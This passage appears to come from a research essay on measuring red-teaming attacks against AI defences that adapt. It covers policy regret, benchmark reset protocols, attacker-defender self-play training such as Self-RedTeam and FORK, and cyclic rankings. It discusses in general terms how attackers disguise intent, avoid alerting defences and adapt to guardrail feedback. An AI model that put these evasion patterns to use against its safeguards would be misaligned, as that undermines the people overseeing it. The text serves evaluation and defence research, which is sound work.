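The problem of comparing methods against an opponent that reacts also arises in online learning, the theory of algorithms that make repeated decisions and learn from the results. In each of T rounds, a player chooses an action x and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The loss function fₜ for round t may depend on all the player's earlier actions. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, which compares the player's total loss with that of the best single action y. Leaving out the averaging over random choices,

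regret = sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − lowest possible sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y).

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out what is wrong with the second sum. It supposes that the player switches to y in every round while the opponent goes on reacting to the original actions, which could never happen. An algorithm can even achieve low regret by provoking the opponent into punishing every action equally, because the alternatives then look just as bad. They propose *policy regret* instead:

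policy regret = sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − lowest possible sum of fₜ(y, …, y).

Now the opponent also reacts to y. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise notes that the usual measure has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

The difference can reverse a comparison of attacks. Suppose a loud attack has a 5% chance of success on its first call but alerts the defence, which cuts the chance to 0.5% on every later call. A quiet attack never alerts the defence and has a 2% chance on every call, but it would also have only a 0.5% chance against an alerted defence. Over 100 calls, the loud attack would succeed 0.05 + 99 × 0.005 = 0.545 times on average. If researchers replayed the quiet attack's prompts against the defence states recorded during the loud attack, they would expect 0.515 successes and conclude that the loud attack was slightly better. If they ran the quiet attack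 against a fresh defence, they would expect two successes.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof uses an opponent that responds only to the player's first action. If the player opens with one particular action, every later round brings the maximum loss; otherwise, no round brings any loss. The player's ordinary regret is zero in both cases, because no later choice would have made a difference. Much the same happens when a provider suspends an account after one bad prompt.

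They also show that a player can limit policy regret against an opponent that remembers only the last m actions. The player repeats each action for a block of more than m rounds, then learns from the average loss over the block. Only the first m rounds of a block still reflect the previous action. With a fixed number of actions, this keeps policy regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

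These bounds don't carry over directly to red-teaming, where a run usually stops at the first success instead of adding up losses. The principle still applies if an "action" means a complete attack method. To compare two methods against a target that adapts, researchers need to run each one for the whole test, from the same starting point.

### Resets, starting states and repeated sequences

A benchmark for responsive targets could follow these rules:

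- Save the defence's full state, including any memory or updated weights, and restore it before testing each attack method.
- Test from several fixed starting states, such as an empty memory and a memory built up during 100 standard attacks, and report them separately.
- Put the requests, including a fixed share of harmless ones, in random order, and use the same set of orders for every attack method.
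- Run each method through the whole sequence, then reset the defence and repeat with another order. An attack that learns across requests needs a reset of its own memory too.
- Report success by position in the sequence, so that readers can see how quickly the defence improves.

When a defence learns during an attack, the unit of repetition is a whole sequence of requests, as it is for attacks that learn across requests. The online-learning study already averages over four random orders. But it also applies McNemar's test, which treats individual requests as independent pairs, although requests in one sequence share a learning history. The improvements are large, so its conclusion probably holds, but the p-values are hard to interpret.

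Ignoring this dependence can make a result look much more precise than it is. Suppose four sequences of 2,000 requests give success rates of 20%, 24%, 28% and 32%. The 95% confidence interval is 26% plus or minus 1 percentage point if all 8,000 requests are treated as independent, but plus or minus 8 points if each sequence's success rate is treated as one observation.

The drawback of this design is that it needs many calls. Five methods making up to 20 calls on each of 100 requests need at most 10,000 calls against a fixed target, but up to 300,000 with three starting states and ten orders. Researchers could reduce the number of calls by freezing copies of the defence at a few points and testing them with the ordinary protocol, which works because a frozen copy is a fixed function. These tests would show how strong the defence had become at each point, but not how it would change in response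 to the attack under test.

Outsiders usually can't reset a commercial system. If they know that its defence depends only on the last m calls, they can discard the first m calls after switching methods, as in the result on limited memory. Otherwise they can assign methods to fresh accounts at random, but if the provider learns from all accounts together, one method's calls can still affect another's results.

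### Training attackers and defenders together

Some researchers deliberately train attackers and defenders together to improve safety. *ACEA* (2026), which describes an arena for testing attackers against defenders, lists five recent projects that do this, including Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*.

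In Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a starting request to hide its intent, and the defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate model judges the answer, and reinforcement learning updates the shared model using the rewards from both roles. Some starting requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of these, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

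Liu and colleagues tested the method on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Attackers trained against a fixed defender settled into a few patterns, while training against a changing defender produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied. Models trained with the method were also more robust than models trained on a fixed set of attacks. On models that already had safety training, the method reduced attack success by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks.

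Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if training reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. A plain refusal scores zero, so the defender can always guarantee at least zero. If some prompt still led to a harmful answer with a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the two sides wouldn't have been in equilibrium. "Safe" here means only safe according to the judge, and they acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is difficult to reach in practice.

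Once joint training ends, the defender is fixed, and researchers can test it like any other hardened model. Measuring progress during training is harder because the latest attacker might succeed against the latest defender half the time throughout, whether both are improving at the same rate or neither is improving. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to save copies of both during training and test attackers and defenders from different stages against each other.

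### Why one ranking may not be enough

Even these saved copies may have no single ranking. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the board game Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games. The second version beat another program, Zen, in every game, yet Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. The Elo system used in chess, which gives each player a single rating, predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three match-ups.

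Balduzzi and colleagues show how to split a table of results into a part that one rating per agent can explain and a cyclic part that it can't. Their method also covers tables of agents against tasks, which match red-teaming more closely because attacks face defences, not each other. Averages describe such a table completely only if every score equals the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty. In that case, a better attack would outscore a worse one by the same amount against every defence.

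Here is an invented table of success rates in which the averages explain nothing.

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Attack B | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Attack C | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

All three attacks have the same average, and so do all three defences. Suppose the developer starts with defence 1 and attackers use A, so the developer adopts defence 2. Attackers switch to B, and the developer moves to defence 3. Attackers switch to C, and the developer returns to defence 1. Each change looks like a large improvement, from 80% to 20% attack success, but after three changes the developer is again using a defence that is weak against A.

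Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) designed the training in *FORK* to avoid this kind of loop. They train an attacker and a *guardrail*, a separate model that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes, and keep every earlier version of both. A table records how often each attacker succeeds against each guardrail within five attempts, with the attacker learning from one attempt to the next. The system then treats the table as a game and solves it to decide which old opponents to train against. They warn that training only against the newest attacker can reopen weaknesses that earlier attackers exposed.

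In the paper's own benchmark, the attacker reads every message from the guardrail and adapts to it. The finished guardrail cut the attack success rate there from 78.4% to 14.1%, averaged over three agents. The guardrail was frozen for this test, so the result doesn't show whether the saved attackers form a single ranking or a cycle.

Training against varied opponents may also help. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained an attacker against varied defenders that were learning at the same time, so that it wouldn't overfit to one of them. The attacker found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. An attacker that succeeds this widely is a useful test for many defences, but only a full table would show whether another attacker does better against a few of them.

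A full table also helps when some defences are near-duplicates. Adding a copy of defence 1 to the invented table raises attack A's average to 57.5% and lowers attack C's to 42.5%, although neither attack has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which chooses the weights by treating the table as a game between attacks and defences. Defence 1 and its copy then share the weight that defence 1 had alone, and the three attacks remain tied.

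*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging can give some tasks no weight, which amounts to letting an adversary select the test. A developer may care about a defence that gets no weight, for instance because it is the one in use. The column for that defence is then more useful to them than any average, especially if each cell holds an anytime profile instead of the success rate at one budget.
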